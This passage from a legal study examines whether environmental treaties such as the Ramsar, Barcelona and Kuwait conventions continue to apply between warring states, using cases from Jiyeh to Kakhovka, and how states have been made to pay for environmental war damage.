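The convention could still have mattered to states downstream. Romania was a party and was not fighting, while Germany was a party and a member of the bombing coalition. Romania could have argued that Germany was breaching its duties by helping to pollute the river, but it does not seem to have done so. Romania hoped to join NATO and had opened its airspace to the alliance's aircraft. The convention's commission continued its work and cooperated with the UN team that sampled the river that summer.

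In April 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice. It claimed, among other things, that they had breached an obligation "not to cause considerable environmental damage" by bombing refineries and chemical plants. It cited no environmental treaty for this obligation, although it cited a 1948 convention on free navigation of the Danube when it complained about destroyed bridges. The Court never ruled on the merits. It dropped two of the cases within weeks and dismissed the other eight in 2004 because it had no jurisdiction.

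This case therefore provides very little evidence about whether an environmental treaty stays in force between enemies. It is more useful as a reminder to check first whether the warring states had joined the treaty.

### The Jiyeh oil spill of 2006

Israel and Lebanon were parties to the Barcelona Convention, the 1976 treaty on pollution of the Mediterranean, when they fought in 2006. Israeli aircraft bombed the fuel tanks of the Jiyeh power station, south of Beirut, on 13 and 15 July. The oil spread along about 150 kilometres of the Lebanese coast and reached Syria.

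Lebanon asked for help from the convention's emergency centre in Malta, known as REMPEC, which advises governments on oil spills and coordinates assistance. REMPEC helped, although governments had written the convention's original emergency protocol for accidental spills, and it arguably did not cover the bombing of a fuel tank. On 17 August, three days after the ceasefire, UNEP and the International Maritime Organization brought governments together near Athens, where they agreed on a clean-up plan costing about €50 million.

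As at Nowruz, the fighting delayed the response. Crews could do little at sea before the ceasefire, and Israel kept up its naval blockade until September. By then much of the oil had sunk or soaked into the beaches.

Neither state is known to have claimed that the Barcelona Convention was suspended. Lebanon pursued its complaint mostly at the UN General Assembly, which asked Israel that December to take responsibility for compensation. The Assembly relied on general principles from the 1972 Stockholm and 1992 Rio declarations. A claim under the convention would have been difficult, because its duties to prevent pollution do not mention attacks, and a dispute can go to arbitration only if both parties agree, either at the time or in advance.

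### The five cases compared

| Case | Claim of suspension | Treaty bodies | Invoked against a state at war | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowruz, 1983 | Iraq claimed that the convention had no effect in armed conflict | ROPME met with both enemies present | Yes, by Iran and by Iraq | Iraq offered a partial ceasefire, but for political reasons |
| Gulf War, 1990–1991 | None known | ROPME needed UN help to recover | Apparently not to any important extent | None visible |
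| Congolese parks, from 1994 | None known | The committee and UNESCO stayed active | Appeals to neighbours, but no formal claim | Slight |
| Danube, 1999 | None known; Yugoslavia was not a party | The Danube commission kept working | Apparently not | None visible |
| Jiyeh, 2006 | None known | REMPEC helped, mostly after the ceasefire | Lebanon relied mainly on other law | None visible |

Treaty bodies usually kept working, but this is limited evidence that the treaties still applied between enemies. REMPEC's help for Lebanon shows that the Barcelona Convention was operating between Lebanon and the states that sent assistance. It does not show that Israel owed Lebanon anything under the convention while they were at war, because two enemies can suspend a treaty between themselves while it stays in force for the other parties. Nowruz is the only case in which two enemies met within a treaty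 body during the war to discuss damage from the fighting, and one of them later denied that the treaty applied.

The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because lawyers remember wars that caused spectacular damage. If a government kept filing its reports on endangered species during a war, there would be no dispute to record, but the filings would be better evidence that treaties continue to apply in wartime than anything that happened in Kuwait.

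### What states told the Commission

To get better evidence, the International Law Commission asked governments in 2013 and again in 2014 whether they had, in their practice, interpreted international or domestic environmental law as applicable in relation to armed conflict. It requested examples of treaties, legislation and court cases.

Jacobsson reported that ten states, about 5 percent of the UN's members, answered the second request: Austria, Belgium, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Peru, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. Belgium, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom had taken part in NATO's 1999 campaign. No other state in the Gulf, Balkan, Congolese or Lebanese cases answered.

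Most of the ten described laws and policies that the Commission had not asked about. Austria and Belgium cited criminal laws against severe environmental damage in war, and the United Kingdom cited its military manual and NATO standards. Germany reported that its forces on missions abroad generally follow German environmental law, unless international or local law requires otherwise. Finland aims for the same level of protection abroad as at home, but admitted that the operation comes first when conditions are difficult. These policies mostly concern how armies run their camps, dispose of waste and store fuel, and contain little about duties to an enemy.

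Peru came closest to addressing the question. It named the treaties on endangered species, World Heritage, biodiversity, the ozone layer and climate change, and argued that war damage undermines the sustainability they are meant to uphold. This implies that the treaties still matter in war, but Peru did not claim that they bind states fighting each other. Spain's reply is weak evidence for the opposite view, because Spain's environmental liability law expressly excludes damage from armed conflict.

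The replies also need to be read with care. Spain reported that it was not a party to any treaty on the topic, and Peru that it was not a party to any convention that dealt with it explicitly. Yet both had joined Additional Protocol I, which bans severe environmental damage, in 1989. The two states may have understood the question narrowly, or may not have checked which treaties they had joined.

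Jacobsson found much more state practice on the law of war. At least 26 states had rules on widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage in their military manuals, and about 36 had relevant national laws. She concluded that during armed conflict itself, states rely on treaties such as Additional Protocol I and ENMOD and on the established principles of the law of war. This practice shows that governments have views on the environment in war, but very few had expressed a view on peacetime treaties.

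### What silence can prove

No state in these five cases is known to have sent a notice suspending an environmental treaty. Governments may have believed that the treaties continued, but it is also plausible that officials never considered the question or saw no need to suspend a treaty that did not restrict their attacks. A government may also have thought a notice was unnecessary because the treaty lapsed automatically between enemies, as the American and British governments believed of similar treaties in 1948.

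International courts have long been cautious about inferring customary law from states' inaction. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors over collisions on the high seas, and that custom therefore forbade such prosecutions. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that this restraint could prove a custom only if states had felt a duty to abstain. By the same reasoning, a state that does not suspend a treaty provides evidence of a customary rule only if it believed that the law kept the treaty in force.

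The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law also accept that a state's silence about another state's claim may show acceptance, provided that the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The UN circulated Iraq's letter of December 1983 to every member, including the six other parties to the Kuwait Convention, and the letter concerned a treaty that protected their own drinking water. If none of them objected, Iraq could argue that they had accepted its view. But several of these governments were helping to pay for Iraq's war, so they had a strong political reason to keep quiet whatever they thought of the law. Romania's silence in 1999 has a similar explanation.

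Under the notice rule in the 2011 articles, the Barcelona Convention remained in force between Israel and Lebanon in 2006 if neither state gave notice, whatever their officials privately thought. But this argument assumes that the notice rule is binding law, which is hard to prove given the lack of state practice.

Practice can also help to interpret a treaty, which is easier than proving a custom. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, practice counts if it establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. The treatment of the Congolese parks is strong evidence of this kind. The World Heritage Convention mentions armed conflict, and for decades its committee of states listed and monitored sites in a country at war, with that country's cooperation. This supports the view that the convention continues to apply in wartime, but does not support the same conclusion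 for treaties with different wording and weaker institutions.

At a 2012 meeting in Lund, before the Commission began its project, the legal scholar Dieter Fleck called for further study of how peacetime obligations continue in war, and for case studies that would bring in other disciplines (Rayfuse and Sjöstedt, 2012, *Summary report of the Workshop on protection of the environment*). Such studies would be most useful if they covered both what governments did and the reasons they gave.

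The most convincing evidence would come from a state at war that carried out a duty towards its enemy, to its own disadvantage, and said that a treaty required it. A formal notice of suspension would also help, especially if other parties objected to it. Iraq's offer in 1983 to let crews repair Iran's wells came close to the first kind of evidence, but Iraq said it made the offer in its neighbours' interests and never cited the convention as a reason.

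## Environmental treaties in the wars since 2022

In November 2022 the parties to the Ramsar Convention demanded that Russia respect its duties under the treaty during its war with Ukraine, which is also a party. Treaty bodies had taken no comparable step in the Nowruz case or the other earlier cases. The demand is good evidence that many states thought the convention still applied between enemies, but it did not stop Russian forces from damaging wetlands.

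### The vote on Ukraine's wetlands

Ukraine had already raised war damage to its wetlands at the Ramsar Convention's 2018 conference of the parties, where Russia urged a "pragmatic and nonpoliticized approach", as EJIL: Talk!'s *Conflict at COPs* recounts. After the full-scale invasion, Ukraine took the issue to the convention's standing committee in May 2022 and to the next conference that November. The conference usually decides by consensus, but it put Resolution XIV.20 to a vote and adopted it by 50 to 7, with 49 abstentions, according to Wang (2024), in *The Unprecedented Ramsar Resolution*.

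The resolution condemned the damage and demanded that Russia respect the convention and withdraw its forces from Ukraine. It encouraged other parties to consider Russia's conduct when choosing people for leadership positions. It also asked the convention's secretariat to assess the damaged sites and advise on repairing them. The parties could not suspend Russia because the convention does not give them that power. Wang notes that conference resolutions do not have the same legal force as the treaty.

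The demand makes sense only if the convention still bound Russia. Its opponents mostly argued that the conference had no mandate to deal with a war, not that the war had suspended the treaty. *The Ramsar split* (Simonov and Davydova, 2025) reports that some governments suggested leaving the matter to the law of armed conflict. That is closer to saying that the law of war displaces the convention, but they may only have preferred another forum.

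The resolution carries limited weight as an interpretation of the treaty. Fifty of the more than 170 parties voted for it and nearly as many abstained, so the vote cannot establish that the parties as a whole agree on what the treaty means. Gabon and Venezuela also pointed out that the conference had not adopted such a resolution when wars damaged wetlands in many other countries.

### Reports, inspections and unused procedures

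Wang found that neither state had used two existing Ramsar Convention procedures that could have been relevant. Ukraine had not cited "urgent national interests" to remove sites from the convention's list, or proposed any for the Montreux Record, a register of listed wetlands whose ecological condition is changing or likely to change. Governments with sites on the register get priority access to expert visits, but experts can hardly visit sites that are mined. Conflict was an explicit reason for only about 1 percent of the entries made in the register between 1993 and 2018.

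Ukraine carried out its duty to report under the Ramsar Convention. On 10 March 2023 it notified the secretariat of changes at 16 occupied sites and possible changes at 15 more near the front line, according to *Ramsar wetlands under fire in Ukraine* (Vasyliuk and Simonov, 2025). This shows that the government treated the convention as being in force. It doesn't show that a state will comply with a treaty to its own disadvantage, because reporting suited Ukraine.

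The secretariat then hired consultants, who combined satellite images, surveys of site managers and visits to six wetlands in May and June 2024. They visited no site that was occupied or close to the front. The Ramsar Convention Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat on the implementation of Resolution XIV.20* (2025) presents their findings on Ukraine's 50 listed sites:

| Change in the site's ecology | Sites | Typical cause |
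|---|---|---|
| Major | 4 | Loss of the water that sustained the wetland |
| Moderate | 27 | Shelling, vehicles, trenches and other military works |
| Minor | 17 | Fewer staff, less money or less access |
| None | 2 | |

The minor changes show how a war can weaken a treaty in places far from the fighting. A government may accept all its duties under the convention but lack the rangers and money to carry them out.

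Since 2015, Ukraine has also repeatedly told the depositaries of various treaties that it cannot guarantee performance in territory Russia occupies. In these notices, Ukraine explains why it may fail to perform in one part of the country, but it does not suspend the treaties. The notices would make little sense if Ukraine thought the war had released it from its obligations altogether. Ukraine therefore still has a duty to conserve wetlands in occupied territory, but it cannot reach them. Wang criticised the 2022 resolution for offering no specific way for Russia, Ukraine and the secretariat to cooperate over such sites.

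### Russia leaves the convention

The lower house of Russia's parliament voted unanimously to leave the Ramsar Convention just before the July 2025 conference in Zimbabwe. Wodne Sprawy's *COP15 brings hope for waterbirds and river dolphins* reports two reasons: the convention had supposedly become politicised, and Russia could not use it to protect its own waterbirds. Russia's ambassador announced the decision at the conference on 25 July.

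Russia's withdrawal from the Ramsar Convention took effect only on 21 December 2025, four months after UNESCO, the convention's depositary, received its formal notice, according to the Ramsar Convention Secretariat's *Denunciation of the Convention by the Russian Federation* (2025). Unless the war had suspended the convention, Russia was bound by it until then, almost four years into the full-scale war. Leaving did not cancel its responsibility for earlier breaches.

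Russia used the ordinary exit clause and did not claim that the war had terminated or suspended the treaty. This supports the presumption of continuity, since a state has less reason to leave a treaty that has already stopped binding it. But the exit applied to Russia's treaty relations with every party, not just Ukraine, so it does not prove that Russia accepted any duty towards Ukraine.

Withdrawal removed the convention's protection from 35 Russian sites covering about 10.3 million hectares. The wetlands in occupied Ukraine stayed on the convention's list because only Ukraine can remove them. Simonov and Davydova suspect that Russia also wanted to avoid a public argument over jurisdiction there. On 28 August, President Vladimir Putin ordered an inventory of Russia's wetlands and new bilateral agreements on waterfowl. These measures could benefit the birds, but other states can no longer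 use the convention to ask Russia whether it is protecting them.

Ukraine asked the Zimbabwe conference to continue the assessment work for as long as necessary. Brazil, China and Venezuela complained that the proposal was late, and China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and Venezuela argued that the conference should keep to scientific and technical matters. The parties approved the extension in a secret ballot by 46 votes to 11, with 52 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–31 July 2025* (2025). Support had fallen slightly since 2022, even though the new text asked mainly for more monitoring.

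### Other treaties that Ukraine could use

Several of the treaties most often mentioned in connection with this war do not bind both Russia and Ukraine.

| Treaty | Subject | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Heritage Convention | Cultural and natural sites | Party | Party |
| Bucharest Convention | Pollution of the Black Sea | Party | Party |
| Espoo Convention | Assessing projects that may harm neighbouring states | Signed, never ratified | Party |
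| Aarhus Convention | Public access to environmental information, decisions and courts | Not a party | Party |
| Bern Convention | European wildlife and habitats | Not a party | Party |

Russia was due to host the World Heritage Committee in Kazan in 2022, but the session did not go ahead. At an extraordinary session in January 2023, the committee put the historic centre of Odesa on both the World Heritage List and the danger list, with six members in favour, one against and 14 abstaining. It added sites in Kyiv and Lviv to the danger list at its next regular session, in Riyadh that September. These are cultural sites, but the decisions show that the same treaty that protected the Congolese parks operated while two of its parties were at war.

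The Bucharest Convention became relevant in December 2024, when two Russian tankers together carrying about 9,200 tonnes of fuel oil broke up in a storm near the Kerch Strait. This was an accident, not an attack, so even the position Iraq took in its first letter of 1983, that the Kuwait Convention applied to a collision, would support applying a regional sea treaty here. The Bucharest Convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other means the parties choose, so Ukraine could not use it to take Russia to court without Russia's agreement.

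The Espoo Convention gave Romania some influence over Ukraine. Romania had long complained about Ukraine's Bystroe canal in the Danube Delta, and in 2008 the parties to the convention found that Ukraine had breached it in how it approved the project. In February 2023, when Russia's war had made the Danube a vital route for Ukrainian grain, Romania protested that Ukraine was deepening the channel. Ukraine replied that it was only doing maintenance, but let Romanian specialists measure the depth. The treaty was not the only reason for this concession, since Romania's political support was valuable to Ukraine. Still, Ukraine did not use the war as a reason to ignore the complaint.

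In January 2023 Azerbaijan began the first arbitration between states under the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty. It brought the case against Armenia over deforestation, pollution and other damage during the decades when Armenian forces controlled territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. A ruling could have settled how the convention applies to occupied land after a war, but in August 2025 the two governments initialled a peace agreement that called for dismissing all such claims. The claim is useful evidence even without a ruling, because Azerbaijan treated the convention as having bound Armenia throughout the occupation.

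### The destruction of the Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam, on the Dnipro River in southern Ukraine, was 30 metres high and held back about 18 cubic kilometres of water, according to *Downstream impact* (Moreland 2023). Russian forces had controlled it since February 2022. An explosion breached it at about three in the morning on 6 June 2023.

UNEP's *Rapid Environmental Assessment of Kakhovka Dam Breach* (2023) cites an estimate that water initially poured out at 30,000 cubic metres a second, more than ten times the usual flow. The flood covered hundreds of square kilometres downstream, including about 120 square kilometres of forest. It directly affected about 100,000 people in 80 settlements, according to the *Post-disaster Needs Assessment* by the Government of Ukraine and the United Nations. Early counts recorded 31 deaths in Ukrainian-controlled areas and an unconfirmed 53 in Russian-controlled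 areas. The Associated Press later reported that hundreds had died in the occupied town of Oleshky alone.

The flood released machine oil and fertiliser, and UNEP identified 54 large facilities that might have leaked chemicals. But it considered the damage upstream even more serious. The reservoir had covered 2,155 square kilometres and supported a mature ecosystem for about 70 years. Its loss cut off irrigation canals and affected the water supply of up to a million people. UNEP judged that much of the ecological damage upstream was highly likely to be irreversible.

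UNEP had to work remotely because the front line ran along the river. The Czech Ministry of the Environment (2025) later organised a project to check UNEP's findings on the ground. CNRS Le journal's *Ukraine : l’environnement pour cible (2)* describes how nature has since returned to the drained area surprisingly quickly. Before 1956 the area was a floodplain known as the Great Meadow, and the Ramsar assessment suggests that restoring it could become one of Europe's largest wetland projects. This complicates the government's plan to rebuild the dam.

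Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam. Dannenbaum (2023) notes in *What International Humanitarian Law Says About the Nova Kakhovka Dam* that experts thought an explosion inside the structure more likely than an outside attack or a structural failure. That points towards Russia, which controlled the site. In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors still had a team of 20 specialists examining the evidence, and planned to name suspects or prepare an indictment by the end of the year, according to УНН's *Підозри у справі про підрив Каховської ГЕС можуть оголосити до кінця року* (2026).

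### Which rules the destruction broke

If someone destroyed the dam deliberately, the most obvious rule to apply is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, to which both states are parties. The article forbids attacking a dam, even one that is a military objective, if the attack "may" release dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. The word "may" makes this stricter than the proportionality rule, which counts only the harm that an attacker should expect.

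The exception in Article 56 is very narrow. An army may attack a dam only if the enemy is using it for something other than its normal function, in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A road ran across the Kakhovka dam, and Ukrainian troops might have used it in a counter-offensive. Dannenbaum argues that this possibility would not satisfy the exception, because the article requires actual use.

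Russia's control of the dam makes it harder to classify the dam's destruction as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and one could argue that blowing up a dam one controls does not qualify. Dannenbaum doubts this reading, with good reason, since sending a flood towards enemy troops and towns is violence against the adversary wherever the explosives were. The argument for calling the destruction an attack is weaker if its only purpose was to remove the road.

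Article 54 avoids this difficulty because it forbids destroying or "rendering useless" the things civilians need to survive, as well as attacking them. These include drinking water supplies and irrigation works. Whoever destroyed the dam almost certainly expected that a lack of water would force people to leave. The article lets a state destroy such things on its own territory to resist an invasion, but only in areas it still controls, so neither Russia nor Ukraine could use that exception.

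The Protocol's environmental ban in Articles 35 and 55 is less certain to apply. The damage was clearly widespread and severe, but whether it was also "long-term" depends, as it did for the Kuwaiti oil fires, on whether that means years or decades. Anyone who emptied the reservoir should have expected it to stay empty until someone rebuilt the dam, which would take years in a war zone. That is probably long enough on the ICRC's reading. On the stricter reading, Russia could reply that a new dam might refill the reservoir within a decade and that the floodplain was already recovering. But the quick recovery after 2023 is not a good answer by itself, because the ban depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. Mahmutovic (2025) used the disaster to argue for amending the thresholds in both the Protocol and ENMOD.

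ENMOD binds both states and has a much lower harm threshold, which the flood easily met. The main question is whether breaching a dam manipulates a natural process. Jarose's broad reading covers the breach if Russia caused it deliberately. A lawyer who takes the narrow reading could reach the same result, because the force of moving water did most of the damage. A critic could answer that the reservoir was artificial and that the 1975 drafts dropped flooding from the list of forbidden acts. The attacker's purpose also matters. The water was the means of causing damage if the attacker wanted the flood to harm or obstruct Ukrainian forces, but the flood looks more like an inevitable side effect if the attacker only wanted to cut the road.

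Russia could be responsible even if the breach was an accident. Just before the breach, the reservoir was at its highest level in 30 years and water was spilling over the top, because the flow through the dam had not followed the seasonal flow of the river. An occupier has duties to maintain public health and supplies, and principle 21 of the 2022 principles would also cover the harm to parts of Ukraine that Russia did not occupy.

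The peacetime treaties help Ukraine much less. Four Ramsar sites underwent major ecological changes, three of them because of the breach, but the convention's clearest duties concern a state's own wetlands. The Bucharest Convention covers pollution that the flood carried to the Black Sea, but UNEP expected little lasting effect there. Treaties on shared rivers mainly address harm that one state causes in another, but most of this harm occurred inside Ukraine. A lawyer could argue that an occupier counts as the state in control upstream, but a case under Article 56 would be far simpler.

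### Gaza and Lebanon

According to UNEP, the war in Gaza had produced about 61 million tonnes of debris by September 2025 and had destroyed 97 percent of the territory's tree crops since 2023. Sewage and water systems had largely collapsed. UNEP began assessing the damage after Palestinian authorities asked it to in December 2023, and it could do so without anyone deciding which treaties applied.

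Few environmental treaties clearly bind both Israel and Palestine. Of the two, only Palestine has joined Additional Protocol I and ENMOD, and only Israel is a party to the Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean. Both have joined the Biodiversity Convention and the World Heritage Convention, but Israel does not recognise Palestine as a state and has told depositaries that Palestinian accessions do not affect its own treaty relations. If Israel is right, the two have no treaty relations that a war could suspend. The World Heritage Committee nonetheless used an emergency procedure in July 2024 to add the Saint Hilarion monastery in Gaza to the World Heritage List and the List of World Heritage in Danger.

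The legal position in Lebanon is simpler because Lebanon and Israel are both parties to the Barcelona and Ramsar conventions. Israeli bombing and shelling burned farmland and woods in southern Lebanon in 2023 and 2024, and human rights groups documented Israel's use of white phosphorus there. Israel said it used these munitions lawfully. In 2024, Israel also heavily bombed the city of Tyre, which has a coastal reserve listed as a Ramsar site. The Ramsar parties did not adopt a resolution on Lebanon like the one on Ukraine.

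Ukraine proposed its own resolution and had about 40 co-sponsors for the 2025 extension, so the difference does not mean that the Ramsar Convention applied in one war and lapsed in the other. But it does support Gabon and Venezuela's complaint. If treaty bodies act only when the victim has enough allies, their decisions are weaker evidence of a general rule.

### The 2026 war with Iran

During the American and Israeli war with Iran, strikes set fire to oil depots around Tehran in March 2026, and residents reported oily black rain. Iranian missiles and drones hit energy installations in neighbouring Gulf states. The war therefore threatened the Gulf, as the Nowruz spill had, and the Kuwait Convention was again the obvious regional treaty.

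Iran could not invoke the convention against the United States or Israel, its main enemies, because neither is a party. Its Gulf neighbours are parties, so they could invoke it against Iran if Iranian attacks polluted the sea. They could also cite Iran's own 1983 claim that the convention's rules prohibited attacks on oil installations. Iran would then have an incentive to adopt Iraq's old position that the convention has no effect in armed conflict.

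The treaties written for war also left large gaps. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Of the three, only the United States is a party to ENMOD, so it had no duty under that treaty towards Iran. The burning of the depots in Tehran fell mainly under customary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Those rules require a commander to take into account the smoke that nearby civilians would breathe, whether or not any environmental treaty is in force.

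### The UN Environment Assembly

The UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, asked UNEP in 2017 to help identify pollution from conflicts early and carry out field assessments. In March 2024 it adopted a further resolution, proposed by Ukraine, on environmental assistance and recovery in areas affected by armed conflict. The resolution called on states to comply with their existing obligations and asked UNEP to develop technical guidance on collecting data about war damage.

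Better data would help with repairs and legal claims, including those before the international register and claims commission for Ukraine. But the 2024 resolution did not specify which environmental treaties remain in force between enemies. States could support it without settling that question, which may be why they adopted it by consensus while the Ramsar parties had to vote. The Assembly does not seem to have adopted another resolution on armed conflict at its next session, in December 2025.

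CEOBS's *Addressing the environmental consequences of conflict, towards the full protection of civilians* (2026) argues that the UN Security Council should routinely address environmental harm when it discusses protecting civilians. It also observes that the idea of sustainable recovery after war has so far begun to gain acceptance only in Ukraine.

### How far the new practice supports continuity

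Practice since 2022 only modestly strengthens the presumption that environmental treaties continue during war. The strongest new evidence concerns treaty obligations between enemies, for which the older record was weakest. In 1948 the American and British governments thought that war suspended treaties of this general kind between opposing states. In 2022 fifty states demanded that Russia perform one such treaty, and Russia eventually withdrew under the treaty's exit clause without arguing that the war had already released it. Azerbaijan's claim against Armenia also supports the presumption.

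This is still too little evidence to establish a customary rule. Most of it comes from one war and one convention, and many of the states that voted wanted to condemn Russia's invasion as much as to interpret the Ramsar Convention. No court has ruled on the question, and the Ramsar parties did not identify any specific Russian attack as a breach of a specific article.

There is much less evidence that the treaties influenced the fighting. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine's listed wetlands, and the Kakhovka dam broke seven months after the Ramsar vote. The convention had more effect outside the fighting, producing a damage assessment and a list of repairs, with money from the United Kingdom and the United States. Romania's dealings with Ukraine suggest that a treaty can have more influence when the state at war values its relationship with the state that complains.

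EJIL: Talk! warns that Russia's exit after the Ramsar vote may discourage other treaty bodies from addressing wars, although it maintains that they have the authority to do so. Tatyana Minaeva, a wetlands expert whom Simonov and Davydova interviewed, thinks the Ramsar parties exceeded their role by condemning the invasion. She suggests allowing wetlands in war zones to be added to the Montreux Record without a request from the government. The World Heritage Committee can already do something similar with its danger list. Such a rule would apply to Lebanon as well as Ukraine, and would let the parties respond to damage without first voting on who was to blame for the war.

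## Reparation and prosecution for environmental damage in war

Claims commissions and courts can sometimes award compensation for war damage or punish those responsible, which the treaty bodies that recorded damage in Ukraine and the Congo could not do. Iraq paid about $5.3 billion for environmental damage from its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, without anyone having to show that it had breached an environmental treaty.

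### What a state owes

Principle 9 of the 2022 principles, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution, requires a state to make full reparation when its wrongful act in relation to an armed conflict damages the environment. This includes reparation for damage to the environment "in and of itself". The wrongful act can be a breach of the law of armed conflict, human rights law, an environmental treaty still in force, or the ban on using force against other states.

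The phrase "in and of itself" covers the loss of an ecosystem's functions, even if nobody owned the ecosystem or made money from it. The International Law Commission's examples are absorbing carbon, keeping air clean and supporting biodiversity. If shelling ruined the marsh in the earlier example, its owner could claim for the lost bird habitat as well as the lost income of people who cut reeds there.

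The Commission relied partly on a 2018 judgment of the International Court of Justice against Nicaragua, which had dug channels through a Ramsar-listed wetland in Costa Rica during a border dispute. *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, a note on the case, records that this was the first time the Court had set compensation for environmental damage. Costa Rica had asked for about $2.9 million for the environmental harm, but the Court awarded $120,000 for lost environmental goods and services, plus a small amount for restoration.

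Principle 25 recommends that when the source of environmental damage is unknown or "reparation is unavailable", States and international organisations take measures so that the damage does not remain unrepaired. They may also consider setting up compensation funds. The Jiyeh oil spill is such a case. In 2014 the General Assembly put the damage to Lebanon at $856.4 million and asked Israel to pay. Israel has not paid, and the trust fund for restoring the coast depends on donations.

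### How Iraq came to pay

The Security Council has much stronger powers. In April 1991, in resolution 687, it held Iraq liable for every loss directly caused by the illegal invasion and occupation, expressly including environmental damage and lost natural resources. It also created a fund and a body to run it, the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC). Iraq accepted liability as part of the ceasefire terms, so the UNCC had to decide only whether each loss had occurred, whether the invasion had directly caused it, and how much it was worth.

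Because Iraq's liability rested on the illegality of the war, claimants did not have to prove that a particular attack was unlawful, that the damage was widespread, long-term and severe, or that Iraq had joined Additional Protocol I. Iraq also had to pay for damage that its opponents caused, because the rules of the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) covered military operations by either side. The UNCC's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) lists the coalition's mobilisation, the movement of refugees and efforts to put out the oil fires among the causes of environmental damage.

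The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The fund took 30 percent of the proceeds at first, 25 percent from 2000 and 5 percent from 2003. Payments stopped in late 2014 while Iraq was fighting Islamic State, and resumed in 2018. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, which brought the total paid for all types of loss to $52.4 billion.

The UNCC dealt with individuals' claims first and began its formal review of the environmental claims only in 2000. Twelve governments submitted 168 environmental claims seeking about $85 billion. By 2005 the UNCC had awarded $5.3 billion on 109 of them, or about 6 percent of the total sought, compared with 15 percent for claims of all kinds.

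### How the UNCC valued the damage

Most of the environmental compensation paid for work, either done or planned. Governments could recover the reasonable cost of fighting the fires, containing the oil, monitoring pollution, screening people's health, and cleaning up. They could also claim for future projects if they documented that these were reasonably necessary, and $4.3 billion of the awards went to Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia for projects that had not yet begun. To value the damage to oil-soaked desert, for example, a panel of experts would decide what treatment the soil needed and estimate the cost.

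This method does not cover the benefits lost while nature recovers, or damage that no project can undo. A panel rejected the argument that international law excluded compensation for such "pure environmental damage", and in some cases it accepted claims for the cost of creating equivalent habitat elsewhere. Saudi Arabia received about $46 million for coastal reserves to make up for its oiled shores. Jordan received about $160 million because refugees brought large herds that overgrazed its rangelands. The panel recognised that these calculations were uncertain and accepted them only where the result seemed reasonable.

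Claims were consistently hard to prove because governments had few measurements from before the war and some places were already polluted. The UNCC gave Iraq $14 million from the fund for technical help in contesting the claims, although Iraq could not appeal against the awards. At Iraq's request, the UNCC monitored whether governments spent their awards on the approved projects. Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia still had unfinished projects when the UNCC closed, and it told them to report annually to the Security Council.

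The UNCC is the best evidence that a state can be made to pay for environmental damage in war, but its circumstances were unusual. Iraq had lost the war, it depended on oil exports that the UN could control, and no permanent member of the Security Council protected it. Other claims commissions have been less generous. The one that Eritrea and Ethiopia set up after their 1998–2000 war held Eritrea liable for starting the war, but rejected Ethiopia's claim for environmental damage because the evidence was too weak.

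### Uganda's debt to the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and won on the main points in 2005, but the two governments could not agree on the amount of compensation. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the International Court of Justice awarded the Congo $325 million, including $60 million for natural resources. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion, according to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages*.

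The Court held that Uganda's responsibility for the looting of natural resources depended on who controlled the territory. Uganda had occupied the Ituri district, so it had a duty to prevent looting there by anyone, including rebel groups. Outside Ituri, it was responsible only for what its own forces did. The rule is demanding for occupiers because they must pay for looting by others that they failed to stop.

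The Court was much less demanding about the amount. It could not establish exactly how much gold, coltan, timber and other goods Uganda was responsible for, so it awarded a single sum within the range the evidence suggested. That sum is close to a Court-appointed expert's estimate of about $59 million. Awarding a single sum lets victims recover something when war has destroyed the records, but it makes future awards hard to predict. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* finds that the judgment raises new questions about evidence and the judicial function.

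The award also covered less environmental damage than its label suggests. Most of the $60 million was for stolen goods, though the Court did take into account the killing of wildlife in protected areas in Ituri. It dismissed the claim for deforestation because the Congo had given it no basis for assessing the damage, although The Citizen lists deforestation among the losses covered.

Uganda had to pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026 (Ventura, *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*).

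### Claims for Ukraine

Russia can veto any Security Council resolution modelled on the one against Iraq, so Ukraine and its supporters are building a compensation system without the Council. It is meant to have a register, a commission and a fund.

The Register of Damage, based in The Hague, has existed since 2023. On 30 September 2026 it opened the last of its 43 categories of claim, including those for environmental damage and plundered natural resources. By then it had received 195,000 claims of all kinds and recorded more than 65,000, according to UNN's *Международный Реестр ущерба открыл для подачи все 43 категории заявлений* (2026). The Ukrainian state files the environmental claims itself, as UNN's *Ukrainians allowed to apply for compensation under new categories* explains. The Register checks whether a claim is eligible and stores the evidence, but it does not value the damage or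 pay for it.

The International Claims Commission for Ukraine will be responsible for valuation. Thirty-five states and the European Union signed the convention to establish it in December 2025, and more have signed since. The commission can start work only once the convention has 25 ratifications and there is enough initial funding, according to Kyiv Post's *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission* (2026). By mid-May 2026 Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Iceland, Ireland and the European Union had ratified the convention, and it was still not in force in late August, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's entry *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*.

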